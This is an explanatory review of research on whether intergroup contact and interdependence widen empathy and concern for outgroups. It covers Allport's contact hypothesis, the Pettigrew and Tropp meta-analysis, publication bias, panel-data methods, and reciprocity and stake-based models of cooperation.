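# Intergroup contact, interdependence and the widening of empathy

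## What the contact hypothesis claims and how it is measured

Intergroup contact is interaction, face to face or online, between members of different groups, such as neighbours of two religions or colleagues who vote for rival parties. Social scientists have studied it since the 1940s, largely because it bears on whether dealing with outsiders makes people care about them. They have asked the same question about interdependence, in which each party's outcome depends on what the other does or on how the other fares, as is often true of traders, in-laws and workmates. A person's ingroup is the group they count as their own, and an outgroup is any other group.

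Empathy means sharing or understanding another person's feelings. People tend to feel less of it for outgroup members, a pattern psychologists call the intergroup empathy bias. In one experiment in *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, people who saw members of the opposing political camp reported less concern for them, less perspective-taking and weaker empathic intentions than people who saw allies or neutral figures. Allies got no more empathy than neutral figures did, so the gap in this experiment came from reduced empathy for opponents.

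The bias can arise between groups with no history of conflict. The South African study *(Not) part of the team* divided about 60 participants into minimal groups, which exist only for an experiment. These were two teams called the Eagles and the Leopards. The Eagles felt sorrier for fellow Eagles than for Leopards when something painful happened to them, and more pleased for them when something good did. Behaviour can follow the same pattern. In the control condition of *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality*, 84% of participants chose to hug an ingroup member and 70% an outgroup member, and nearly all the others offered a handshake. In a second condition, meant to foster the belief that empathy is unlimited, the figure was 86% for both ingroup and outgroup members.

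It is less clear how general the bias is. Čolić (2023), in *Intergroup Empathy*, reviewed the literature and found the bias throughout the studies of neural responses but only in some of the studies of behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* pooled 30 studies of stronger responses to ingroup members during empathy tasks, with 880 participants in total, but the median study had only about 20. Čolić then ran four experiments with football fans, whom she chose to rule out the possibility that people were hiding a bias out of politeness. The fans showed no bias when they rated pain without any context. They showed it only when the painful event was directly relevant to their identity as fans, such as a foul in a match. If the bias depends this much on the situation, changing the situation could reduce it.

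### Allport's hypothesis and its conditions

The best-known remedy of that kind is the contact hypothesis, which the American psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) against the background of racial desegregation in the United States. Writers of the 1930s and 1940s had disagreed about whether interracial contact would lead to fear and open conflict or to mutual regard. Early evidence favoured the optimists. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes a survey of white seamen in the newly desegregated Merchant Marine, which found that the more voyages they had taken with Black crewmates, the more positive their racial attitudes were. According to *Intergroup Contact Theory* (Müller, Ninković and colleagues), a sailor's birthplace and schooling made little difference.

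Prejudice is a negative attitude to people because of the group they belong to. Allport claimed that contact between groups reduces prejudice if the contact meets four conditions, and he warned that contact in bad circumstances could increase it.

Equal status means that the groups have equal standing within the situation, whatever their standing outside it. Two pupils sitting the same exam have equal status, but a householder and her cleaner do not. Common goals are ends that both groups want, as when all the players in a mixed football team want to win. Cooperation means that members of the two groups have to work together to reach those goals, like two people carrying a wardrobe downstairs. Common goals and cooperation usually occur together, but not always. For example, the members of a cricket team may all want to win the match while competing with one another for individual bonuses.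 Support can come from authorities, law or custom, as when a head teacher seats children of different backgrounds side by side and makes clear that she approves.

Some settings meet all four conditions. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) describes Norwegian army boot camp as about as close to the ideal as one could hope. Recruits from the ethnic majority and minorities share a room for eight weeks. They hold the same rank, pursue the unit's goals, need one another to complete their tasks, and answer to an authority that enforces the arrangement.

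Allport proposed that contact works only when all the conditions are met. Pettigrew and Tropp proposed that the conditions merely help, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people come to like what they often encounter, even without special circumstances. The disagreement has been hard to settle, partly because most researchers do not describe the contact they studied in enough detail to show which conditions held. Pettigrew and Tropp tried to rate each condition separately across 515 studies but could do so for only a subset.

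What counts as contact also varies. Pettigrew and Tropp count only face-to-face interaction, so living near an outgroup does not qualify. For example, in a study of interracial dormitories at the University of Michigan, living in a mixed building was only weakly related to prejudice. They set that result aside and used white students' reports of whether they had Black acquaintances. Lowe also counts online contact. Under these definitions, contact can range from a few minutes' conversation on a doorstep to the thousand-odd hours of the boot camp.

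### Four outcomes that studies run together

Allport's hypothesis is about prejudice, but the most important question for outsiders is whether contact leads anyone to care about them. A person can lose a prejudice against a group without coming to care about its members. If a Christian footballer spends a season with a Muslim teammate, at least four things might change.

1. He may come to like that teammate. A researcher can ask whether the two still train together, or count his Muslim friends.
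2. His attitude to Muslims as a whole may improve. The usual instrument is a questionnaire or a "feeling thermometer", on which he rates how warmly he feels towards the group. The spread of a changed attitude from the people met to their whole group is called generalisation.
3. He may feel more empathy, for instance by being sorrier than before when he hears that a Muslim stranger is hurt.
4. He may show non-instrumental concern, which is a readiness to bear a cost for another's good when nothing is expected in return. He might give money to a Muslim stranger who will never learn where it came from.

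Any of these can happen without the others. He may treat his teammate as an exception and not change his opinion of Muslims in general, or he may think well of Muslims in general but still keep his money.

Most contact studies measure attitudes towards the whole outgroup. Of the 1,351 tests that Pettigrew and Tropp sorted by type of generalisation, 1,164 (86%) concerned the whole outgroup and 152 only the people met. Similarly, 85% of the effects in Lowe's collection of recent experiments, which includes only those that separate contact from other ingredients such as job training, concern the outgroup in general, and the rest include the people met. Empathy appears less often, partly because Pettigrew and Tropp required prejudice to be the outcome, which excluded studies that measured only empathy. Lowe's rule is wider and includes measures of intergroup relations generally.

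The result also depends on which attitudes a study measures. Tropp and Pettigrew, in *Differential Relationships Between Intergroup Contact and Affective and Cognitive Dimensions of Prejudice*, found that contact is more strongly associated with feelings about an outgroup than with beliefs about it. Researchers who ask how warmly people feel towards immigrants will therefore tend to find a stronger association with contact than those who ask what people think immigrants are like.

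Acts that involve a sacrifice are harder to measure than attitudes. Lowe separates what people say from what he calls incentivised outcomes, which involve real money or observed behaviour. These make up half of the effects he took from the American Economic Association's register of trials, but only 24% of those from two registers that political scientists and psychologists use more. Even an incentivised outcome need not reveal concern. A cricketer who picks a player of another caste for his next match may do so because the man bowls well. The dictator game is a more direct test of concern. A participant receives a sum of money and decides how much to keep and how much to give to a recipient, who has no say. But the giver may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly, a distortion known as an experimenter demand effect. Attitudes therefore have by far the most evidence,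 and a large change in attitude is at best indirect evidence that concern has grown.

### Reading an effect size

One researcher uses a thermometer, another counts friends, a third records donations. To compare them, researchers state results in standard deviations, written σ. The standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread around the average, and the effect size is the change that a treatment causes divided by that spread:

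effect size = (average with contact − average without contact) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose answers on a thermometer from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 degrees. If contact raises the average from 50 to 52, the effect is 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08σ. An effect of 0.43σ would be a rise of nearly 11 degrees.

For a yes/no outcome, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who say yes. At 50% this is 0.5, so an effect of 0.08σ is 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, and contact moves the share from 50% to 54%. When the behaviour is rare, the standard deviation is smaller, so the same effect equals fewer percentage points.

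| Effect size | Yes/no outcome that starts at 50% | Yes/no outcome that starts at 10% | Rank of the average treated person among 100 untreated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08σ | 54% | about 12% | 53rd |
| 0.20σ | 60% | 16% | 58th |
| 0.43σ | about 71% | about 23% | 67th |

The last column assumes that answers follow a bell curve and counts from the most prejudiced person upwards.

Surveys more often yield a correlation, *r*, a number between −1 and 1. In contact research a negative *r* means that people with more contact have less prejudice. The standard conversion is

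effect size = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

The average correlation in Pettigrew and Tropp's analysis, *r* = −0.21, converts to −0.42 ÷ 0.978, or about 0.43σ less prejudice. The conversion assumes two equally large groups, one with contact and one without. Real contact comes in degrees, so the figure is an approximation.

Pettigrew and Tropp say that most psychologists would call their average effect size "small" to "medium", while Müller and colleagues call the same average substantial by the standards of social science, so the numbers are more useful than the labels.

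### How researchers try to establish cause

A correlation of −0.21 between contact and prejudice does not establish that contact reduces prejudice. The seamen who had sailed most often with Black crewmates were the least prejudiced, but perhaps the least prejudiced men had been the most willing to sail with them. This problem arises in every observational study, where researchers record what people do without intervening.

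When researchers randomly assign people to intergroup contact or a comparison group, the groups differ beforehand only by luck, so a later difference larger than luck would produce must come from the treatment. What the comparison group does still matters. If players in religiously mixed football teams become more tolerant than people who played no football, the cause could be the football. Comparing them with players in single-religion teams isolates the effect of mixing.

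Some researchers use quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning people to them at random. Pettigrew and Tropp describe a 1951 study that compared housing projects in Newark, where officials put Black and white tenants in separate buildings, with projects in New York City, where officials assigned flats regardless of race or personal preference. White women in the New York projects thought better of their Black neighbours than those in Newark did. The tenants had not chosen their neighbours, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but the two cities may have differed in other ways.

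Even well-designed studies can mislead when taken together, because positive findings are more likely to be published than null results. This is called publication bias. One sign of it is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, since small studies give less precise estimates and only large effects look convincing in them. Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies, inherits this bias when it averages published results. A related problem arises within a single study when a researcher measures ten things and reports only the two that worked, or tries several analyses until one succeeds (known as p-hacking).

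Preregistration is the main defence against selective reporting. Researchers publish a study's plan and main outcomes before they analyse the results, so readers can check whether the reported outcomes match the planned ones. Reviewers can also search the registers for studies that never appeared in a journal. Lowe searched three registers, identified 53 eligible contact experiments and found results for 41 of them.

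Lowe acknowledges that preregistered experiments support conclusions only about settings like those in which researchers run them. Nobody can randomly assign two towns to a century of trade or intermarriage. To study questions on that scale, researchers look for natural experiments, which are real events that assign people to conditions almost at random. Lowe mentions Indonesia's population resettlement programme, which produced communities with very different ethnic mixes. He left natural experiments out of his analysis because researchers seldom preregister such work and someone has to judge how close to random the assignment really was.

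## Theories of how contact and mutual dependence could widen concern

Suppose a Christian football player cares more about his Muslim teammate after a season together. Psychologists who study contact look at how the season changed his thoughts and feelings. He may have learnt more about Muslims, become less nervous around them, or begun to feel what his teammate feels. Biologists and economists who study interdependence look at what each man gains from the other. Both explanations can be true of the same friendship, but they lead to different predictions about who else the player will come to care about and what will happen when the team breaks up.

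### Knowledge, anxiety and empathy

Allport and his contemporaries thought that contact worked mainly by teaching people about the outgroup. In the United States, the Human Relations Movement applied this idea by holding "Brotherhood Dinners" every February, where guests from different groups could discover how similar they were. In 1985 the psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan emphasized anxiety instead. People who expect a meeting with outsiders to be awkward or hostile feel threatened, and a few uneventful meetings may remove the threat. Other researchers proposed that contact, especially friendship, leads people to take the outgroup's perspective and empathise with its members.

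Contact might affect prejudice through knowledge, anxiety and empathy, which are therefore called possible mediators. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, tested all three by pooling 54 studies with 91 separate samples. For each mediator, they estimated how strongly contact is associated with the mediator, and how strongly the mediator is associated with prejudice among people with the same amount of contact. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the association between contact and prejudice that runs through the mediator.

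| Mediator | Samples (participants) | Contact to mediator | Mediator to prejudice | Product | Share of the whole association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 17 (2,543) | +0.22 | −0.078 | −0.017 | 6% of −0.30 |
| Anxiety | 60 (13,343) | −0.29 | +0.312 | −0.090 | 31% of −0.29 |
| Empathy and perspective-taking | 14 (2,362) | +0.35 | −0.320 | −0.112 | 30% of −0.37 |

Pettigrew and Tropp report the links, and the last two columns are calculated from them. People with more contact know more about the outgroup, but this knowledge is associated with only slightly less prejudice. Anxiety and empathy each account for nearly a third of the association between contact and prejudice. In the nine samples where researchers measured both, the two together accounted for about half of it, and the rest remains unexplained.

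The correlation of +0.35 between contact and empathy is the most direct evidence on whether contact widens empathy. It converts to about 0.75σ, which would be a large effect if contact caused all of it, but empathetic people may seek out more contact. Publication bias is less of a concern here, since ten of the fourteen empathy samples came from unpublished work and gave similar results to the published ones. Because there were few studies, Pettigrew and Tropp had to combine empathy with perspective-taking, although a person can understand how someone feels without caring about it.

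They suggest that the mediators may work in sequence, so that anxiety has to fall before empathy can grow. The correlations are compatible with this. People who are less anxious about an outgroup tend to empathise with it more (*r* = −0.32), whereas knowledge and empathy are almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05). To test the sequence, researchers would need to follow people over time or lower their anxiety experimentally.

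### What happens to the boundary between groups

If the footballer comes to feel warmly towards his teammate, social psychologists have proposed three ways he might see the teammate, each with different consequences for how far that warmth extends to other people.

Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued in the 1980s that good contact makes people see one another as individuals. A player on a mixed team learns about a Muslim teammate's job, jokes and bad knee, and the man's religion becomes one fact among many. If the player gets to know enough Muslims this way, "Muslim" stops being a useful guide to what a person is like. But if he stops thinking of his teammate as a Muslim, knowing him may not affect his opinion of Muslims at all.

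Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common ingroup identity model starts from the fact that people favour their ingroup. If Muslim and non-Muslim players on a team come to think of themselves as one group, each will treat the others as he already treats his own people. The mechanism is attractive because it uses favouritism instead of trying to abolish it, but it only moves the boundary between ingroup and outgroup. Muslims outside the team gain nothing unless the shared identity is wide enough to include them, as "people from this town" might be, and players on rival teams may be treated worse.

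Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown thought that groups should stay distinct and value each other as partners. For example, one group in a valley might herd and another farm, with each needing what the other produces. A farmer who deals with an honest herder still sees him as a herder, so her good opinion of him can spread to other herders. But her bad opinion of a herder who cheats her can spread too. People may also be more anxious when group membership is so prominent.

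These accounts are compatible. Pettigrew suggested in 1998 that they could be stages of one process, in which people first get to know individuals, then become aware of them as members of a group, and finally see everyone as part of a larger group. In 2008, Pettigrew and Tropp cited studies in which contact worked partly through a broader view of the ingroup, as Gaertner and Dovidio would expect, and others in which it worked through seeing outgroup members as different from one another, which fits Brewer and Miller's account. They did not pool these studies.

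### Whether the mind tracks race or alliances

The common identity model depends on group boundaries being movable, which is hard to believe of race. By 2001, two decades of experiments had found that people always noted a stranger's race. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, thought that people noted race as a clue to alliances. They argued that our ancestors travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to look racially different, so natural selection could not have favoured a mechanism for noticing race. But our ancestors did need to know who would side with whom, and a mind that tracks alliances would pick up any visible feature that predicts them, such as dress, dialect or, in a segregated society, skin colour.

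Kurzban and colleagues showed Californian students photographs of eight young men, each paired with remarks from a quarrel between two basketball teams. Each team had two Black and two white players. The students saw each of the 24 remarks for 8.5 seconds, then took a surprise test on who had said what. Their mistakes showed how they had sorted the men, since someone who sorts by race will more often confuse one white man with another than with a Black man. The strength of sorting is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

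When all the players wore the same colour, so that only their words revealed their team, the students sorted more by race (0.67) than by team (0.31). When the teams wore grey and yellow, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. In a repetition with new faces, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not significantly different from zero. Sorting by sex, which the researchers tested by replacing the Black men with white women, fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. They concluded that less than four minutes in a world where race did not predict alliances had been enough to weaken a lifelong habit of sorting people by race.

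In *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, Pietraszewski (2021) pointed out that the experiment's design could not establish that conclusion. Both teams were racially mixed in every version, so only the shirts changed. The standard method of correcting for chance errors was also faulty. Pietraszewski added the missing baseline, in which the same men wore the same shirts but said nothing that revealed any teams. Participants sorted strongly by race (0.75) and sex (0.80) but not by shirt. When the conversation revealed racially mixed teams, sorting by race fell to about 0.5 in both a football and a basketball version, and sorting by sex fell less. This better test still supported the alliance hypothesis.

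The teams in these experiments were in conflict, which would be discouraging if widening concern required it. But Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that peaceful cooperation also reduced sorting by race, without a common enemy or team colours.

All of these experiments measure memory errors rather than concern. Also, if a few minutes of mixed alliances can weaken an old boundary between groups, a return to segregated alliances might restore it just as quickly.

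### Repeated exchange and a stake in the partner

The alliance hypothesis concerns how people recognise who is on their side, and theories of interdependence explain why they would help those people. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that unrelated individuals could evolve to help one another if they met repeatedly and returned favours. The political scientist Robert Axelrod developed the idea in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. In a single round each player does better by giving nothing, although both are better off if both give than if neither does.

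Repeated encounters can make giving worthwhile for both players. Suppose that giving takes *c* = 1 from the giver and provides *b* = 3 to the receiver, and that after every round the probability of another is *w* = 0.75, so a pair lasts 1 ÷ (1 − *w*) = 4 rounds on average. Two players who give as long as the other gives each gain 2 a round, or 8 in total on average. A player who takes the first 3 and gives nothing ends up with 3, because the partner stops giving. In general, players do better to keep giving when *w* × *b* exceeds *c*, which here means when the chance of another round is above one third. This holds even if neither player cares about the other, but both do better to stop when they know that the current round is the last.

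Reciprocity can nevertheless give each player a reason to help outside the game. A player who keeps her partner from dropping out through injury or bankruptcy saves the rest of a beneficial relationship. In the example, she should be willing to give up as much as 8 to do this, even if the partner never finds out. She has a stake in her partner, meaning that she benefits from the partner's continued presence or wellbeing. Barclay (2020), in *Reciprocity creates a stake in one's partner*, proposes that such stakes explain why people make sacrifices for friends who cannot repay them or will never know. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, distinguishes reciprocity, in which help depends on what comes back, from pseudoreciprocity, in which help is unconditional because the return follows anyway. Watering a tree for its shade is pseudoreciprocity, since the tree cannot cheat.

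A stake shrinks if the partner is easy to replace. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, adds a third party who can take the partner's place with probability *f*. If help costing *a* raises the partner's chance of staying by Δ*w*, secret help pays when

(1 − *f*) × Δ*w* × (*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *w*) > *a*

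With the numbers above, help that raises the chance of staying from 0.75 to 1 is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 if no replacement exists, 1 if a replacement is available half the time, and nothing if one is always available. Public help is different because onlookers may refuse to deal with someone who let a partner down. If they refuse often enough, the chance to switch partners makes people more willing to help in public and less willing to help in secret. A donation that others can see is therefore weak evidence of concern.

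Experiments by Pleasant and Barclay, described in Barclay's 2025 paper, tested this with people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma and could then help their partner anonymously. Players were more willing to pay to keep a cooperative partner in the game than merely to increase that partner's earnings, and less willing to pay if a good alternative was available. They valued keeping the partner but not particularly the partner's earnings, as one would expect from people who see a partner as useful. However, strangers in a short experiment have little time to come to see each other in any other way.

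### From a stake to affection

In *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018) propose that the love friends feel for each other evolved as a way of registering their stake in each other's welfare. They define fitness interdependence as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes, which is positive between parents who share a child and negative between a predator and its prey. Their work builds on the biologist Gilbert Roberts's 2005 stakeholder model, which deals with stakes between individuals who may not be related.

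One example is *osotua*, a relationship among Maasai herders whose name means "umbilical cord". Herders choose partners through something like courtship, and each must then give livestock when the other is in need, without expecting repayment. This makes both herds more likely to survive. Another example is a military unit, whose members can come to feel more bound to one another than to their families. An evolutionary explanation in terms of self-interest is compatible with non-instrumental concern in such cases. A herder can love his partner for the partner's own sake, even though his ancestors may have left more descendants because they loved useful partners.

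This also means that people can feel they have a stake in each other's welfare when they don't. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that leaders can create this feeling by calling followers "brothers" or putting them through extreme rituals, and that the result can be suicide bombing. If false cues can create concern where no interdependence exists, concern might also persist after interdependence has ended.

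In Barclay's model, people who cannot leave a partner have more reason to care for that partner. Aktipis and colleagues worry, however, that people with no choice of partner, as in some arranged marriages, may find it harder to build a mutually beneficial relationship, and that a partner who cannot leave is easier to exploit. Being unable to leave may therefore strengthen concern in a fair relationship but weaken it in an unfair one.

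In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) propose the interdependence hypothesis, that in prehistory humans, unlike other great apes, came to depend on finding food together. They model this as a stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but two who give up their hares can catch a stag, and half a stag is worth far more than a hare. Each hunter needs his partner to be alive, fit and willing, and so has a direct interest in the partner's wellbeing. They argue that people therefore evolved a motive to help their partners, and that competition between groups later extended this motive to the whole group, as shared customs came to mark who belonged to it.

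Some of their evidence comes from children. Three-year-olds who had worked together to obtain rewards divided them more equally than children who had worked side by side or not at all, while chimpanzees rarely shared, whether or not they had worked together. This fits a human tendency to treat collaborators well, but the children were dividing something they had earned jointly, so they may have been acting on a sense of fair shares rather than concern for the other child. The origin of the tendency is also disputed. Kristen Hawkes, following Sarah Hrdy, traces it to infants' need to win care from several adults. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) try to combine this account with the foraging one in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*.

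In the second step of Tomasello's hypothesis, dependence widened people's circle of concern (the beings they care about for their own sake) from partners to the group. This happened because the group had rivals, which makes the hypothesis less hopeful than it first appears.

### Does help outlast the dependence?

A person with a stake in someone and a person who values them for their own sake can behave identically for years. Let *s* be the share of a partner's gain that comes back to the helper. Helping pays when

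*s* × benefit > cost

Suppose a grocer depends on a farmer from another ethnic group, and her stake in the farmer's welfare is *s* = 0.1. If she gives up 4 to provide help worth 50 to the farmer, she gets back 0.1 × 50 = 5, so she helps. When she retires, her stake and the return both fall to 0, and if she is purely self-interested, she stops helping.

Now suppose that over the years she has come to value the farmer for his own sake, so that she gives his welfare a weight *v* = 0.1 relative to her own. She helps when

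(*s* + *v*) × benefit > cost

While they trade, the left side is 0.2 × 50 = 10. After she retires, it is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 4, so she still helps. The test of whether interdependence has produced non-instrumental concern is therefore whether help continues after the dependence ends.

The test works only if her stake disappears completely and she knows it. If retirement only reduced her stake to 0.09, for instance because her son took over the shop, helping would still return 4.5, more than the 4 it costs, so she could help without caring about the farmer. She also has to help in secret, or she might be protecting her reputation. If she stops helping, she may still care a little. A weight of 0.05 makes the help worth only 2.5 to her, so she would refuse to pay 4 but would pay 2. Researchers should therefore let her choose whether to help at several prices.

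Help that persists despite all these precautions could still have a less flattering explanation. Tomasello and colleagues describe a rival theory, the "Big Mistake Hypothesis", which holds that people are generous to strangers because their instincts evolved in small groups where almost everyone was kin or would be met again. On this view, the grocer still instinctively treats the farmer as a future partner. But if she knows she will get nothing in return and helps anyway because she wants him to do well, her concern is non-instrumental, even if an evolutionary mistake produced it.

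Other observations could separate the theories. Giving people facts about an outgroup without having them meet its members would isolate the effect of knowledge. Bringing people together under a shared name but with no joint task would separate common identity from alliance, since an alliance depends on cooperation and can exist without a label. If people anonymously gave help that made a partner richer but no more available, that would count against the theory that they help only because they have a stake in him. Whom people help would also be informative. Suppose the footballer's team has disbanded and he can secretly give money to one of three people.

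| If the season worked by making him... | His former teammate | A Muslim stranger | A Christian from a rival team |
|---|---|---|---|
| see individuals | gives more | little change, unless he got to know many Muslims | no change |
| identify with the whole team | gives more while he still feels part of it | no change, unless the shared identity includes the stranger | may give less |
| value Muslims as a distinct group | gives more | gives more | no change |
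| need his teammate | no change once the need has gone | no change | no change |

Concern that evolved to track a person's stake in others' welfare might fade over months after a team disbands instead of vanishing that day. Researchers who measure help only in the following week could therefore mistake a slow decline for lasting concern.

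## Surveys and the 2006 meta-analysis

Researchers who study contact mostly rely on questionnaires about people's contact with an outgroup and their feelings towards it. By the end of the twentieth century there were hundreds of such studies, but the average review covered fewer than 60 articles, and reviewers disagreed about what the research showed. Some concluded that contact usually reduces prejudice. Others thought that it improved attitudes only towards the individuals people had met, or that the research was too crude to support any conclusion.

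Pettigrew and Tropp tried to find every relevant study written between 1940 and the end of 2000, and wrote to researchers for unpublished work. They collected 515 studies of 250,089 people in 38 countries. These contained 713 independent samples, meaning groups of participants that do not overlap. About half the samples concerned racial or ethnic groups, and the rest concerned groups such as gay people, the elderly, and people with disabilities or mental illness. Most of the studies (71%) came from the United States.

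Contact was consistently but not strongly associated with lower prejudice. People with more contact were less prejudiced in 94% of the samples, but the average correlation was −0.21, which means that contact and prejudice shared only about 4% of their variation (the square of the correlation). The correlation was weakest for contact through tourism (−0.11) and strongest in recreational settings (−0.30). It was almost as strong for attitudes to the whole outgroup (−0.213) as for attitudes to the people met (−0.231), so the reviewers who doubted that attitudes generalise seem to have been too pessimistic.

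### The few experiments

Only 5% of the studies were true experiments, 24% were quasi-experiments, and 71% were surveys and other field studies. Pettigrew and Tropp found a larger average effect in the experiments, −0.336 (about 0.71σ), and took this as confirmation that contact causes the reduction in prejudice. The results vary with the kind of outgroup.

| Type of study | All samples | Racial and ethnic outgroups | Other outgroups |
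|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and field studies | −0.204 (492 samples) | −0.215 (299) | −0.186 (193) |
| Quasi-experiments | −0.237 (168) | −0.211 (54) | −0.251 (114) |
| Experiments | −0.336 (36) | −0.221 (9) | −0.377 (27) |

Only nine of the 36 experimental samples involved racial or ethnic outgroups, so in 2006 the case that contact reduces prejudice against another ethnic group rested on very few experiments. The average effect in those nine samples was practically the same as in the surveys of contact with such groups. The larger effect in experiments overall came entirely from contact with other groups, such as disabled or elderly people. All 36 samples together had 2,947 participants, about 1.5% of the people in the analysis.

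### Allport's conditions help but are not required

Pettigrew and Tropp identified 134 samples in which the contact was part of a programme designed to meet Allport's conditions. The average correlation was −0.287 in these samples and −0.204 in the rest. Part of the difference arose because studies of these programmes tended to have more reliable measures and better comparison groups, but some of it remained after Pettigrew and Tropp adjusted for this. For racial and ethnic outgroups, the difference was smaller (−0.262 against −0.210) and could have been due to chance.

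The conditions are not necessary, because prejudice was lower among people with more contact even where nobody had arranged for them. In a study from the last days of apartheid in South Africa, white housewives who had close contact with their African domestic workers thought better of Africans in general, although the relationship was very unequal. The correlation was only −0.09, however, less than half the average. A sample outside a programme may also still meet the conditions, since friends usually have equal status and common goals without a researcher's help.

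It is unclear which condition matters most. Within the programmes, samples with common goals, cooperation or equal status did no better than samples without them. The 31 samples with only an authority's support showed almost the same average effect (−0.286) as the 103 that met two or more conditions (−0.290). Pettigrew and Tropp suggested that this support may be especially important, but they warned against relying on it alone, because an authority that supports contact between competing or unequal groups can increase hostility. The conditions usually occurred together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

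### Missing studies

Pettigrew and Tropp ran six tests for publication bias, and five showed little sign of it. For example, they calculated that it would take more than 1,200 missing samples with an average effect of zero to make the overall result statistically insignificant. Small samples did not show larger effects than big ones. The 119 samples from unpublished work had a slightly stronger average correlation (−0.237) than the published ones (−0.211).

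The sixth test produced a very different result. It uses a method by Jack Vevea and Larry Hedges that assumes a study is much more likely to become available if it passes a threshold of statistical significance. Vevea ran the analysis and estimated that many small studies with small effects were missing. After he corrected for them, the average effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 118 samples with separate comparison groups and strong controls, the corrected effect was −0.109, about half the headline figure.

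The comparison with unpublished work is the most direct of the six tests, but it works only if the unpublished studies that Pettigrew and Tropp found resemble those they did not find. About 70% of the ones they found were graduate dissertations, which universities keep whatever the result. An experiment that a researcher abandoned after disappointing results leaves no such record. The true average correlation could therefore be much weaker than −0.21. Across preregistered trials, where abandoned studies are easier to trace, Lowe found an average effect of about 0.1σ, less than a quarter of the 0.43σ to which −0.21 converts.

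### Tolerant people seek out contact

Even a complete collection of surveys would leave the problem of self-selection. Pettigrew and Tropp therefore rated how much choice participants had about contact. If selection produced the correlation between contact and prejudice, the correlation should be strongest where people could choose freely. It was −0.280 in samples with no choice, −0.190 with some choice and −0.218 with full choice. The studies without choice were also better designed, and once Pettigrew and Tropp took account of quality, choice made no difference.

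This is evidence that selection is not the whole explanation, but it comes from comparing different studies. Children in a small mixed class have no choice about whom they meet, but they may also have far more contact than an adult who reports a few acquaintances from another group. That extra contact could hide an effect of selection among the adults. Pettigrew and Tropp, as quoted by Müller and colleagues, nevertheless saw "little need to demonstrate further contact's general ability to lessen prejudice".

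### Following the same people over time

One way to deal with selection is to survey the same people repeatedly, in a panel. For years, the standard method of analysing panels was the cross-lagged panel model, in which the analyst compares people who had the same attitude in the first year to see whether those with more contact that year had better attitudes the next. This does not rule out selection, though it may appear to.

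Suppose Anna usually rates immigrants at 70 degrees on a feeling thermometer and sees immigrant friends every week, while Ben usually rates them at 40 and has no immigrant friends. Their ratings vary for reasons unrelated to contact, and one year both happen to answer 55. The next year, both return to their usual ratings. An analyst who compares the two years would see Anna become 15 degrees warmer and Ben 15 degrees colder, and could wrongly conclude that contact improved Anna's attitude.

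A newer method, the random-intercept model, avoids this mistake by separating each person's usual level from their ups and downs. The analyst tests whether Anna becomes warmer than her usual level after a year in which she had more contact than she usually does, rather than comparing her with Ben. The contact hypothesis predicts this within-person change. A stable difference between Anna and Ben could come from anything that affects both contact and attitudes, such as personality or upbringing.

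Sengupta, Reimer and colleagues (2023), in *Does Intergroup Contact Foster Solidarity With the Disadvantaged?*, applied the newer method to seven yearly waves of a survey with more than 22,000 New Zealanders of European descent. They studied contact with Māori and support for Māori political causes. People who generally had more good interactions with Māori were more supportive, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.47. But when people had more good contact than usual in one year, it did not lead them to be more supportive than usual the next. For each extra point of contact, support for Māori protests rose by an estimated 0.007 points, with both measured on seven-point scales, and the data ruled out a rise of more than about 0.03.

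Political support might be harder to change than prejudice, and Sengupta and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of the same survey in which contact appeared to increase warmth towards minorities. But in *Replicating and extending Sengupta et al. (2023)*, Hodson and Meleady (2024) measured racism and warmth among white British people and again found no within-person effect of contact. Their study had three waves and began with 946 participants.

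*A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It covers 31 datasets from 21 published studies, with 33,348 participants in total, including Turkish schoolchildren asked about Syrian refugees and students at a Californian university. Contact predicted later attitudes in the traditional model but not in the random-intercept model, although people with more contact still had better attitudes in general. The effect also disappeared in a third model, which accounts for people's answers from all earlier waves and not only the latest one. Much of the published evidence that contact improves attitudes over time therefore seems to depend on a method that counts stable differences between people as change.

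### Bad encounters

Early researchers mostly studied positive contact, often in programmes designed to be pleasant. This may be one reason why more contact went with less prejudice in 94% of the samples in the 2006 analysis. In 2012 Fiona Kate Barlow and colleagues found that the link between bad contact and increased prejudice was stronger than the link between good contact and reduced prejudice.

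Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, pooled 238 samples with 152,985 participants and found the same asymmetry. It was larger where people could avoid contact and had reasons to, for example in informal settings or when the outgroup was stigmatised.

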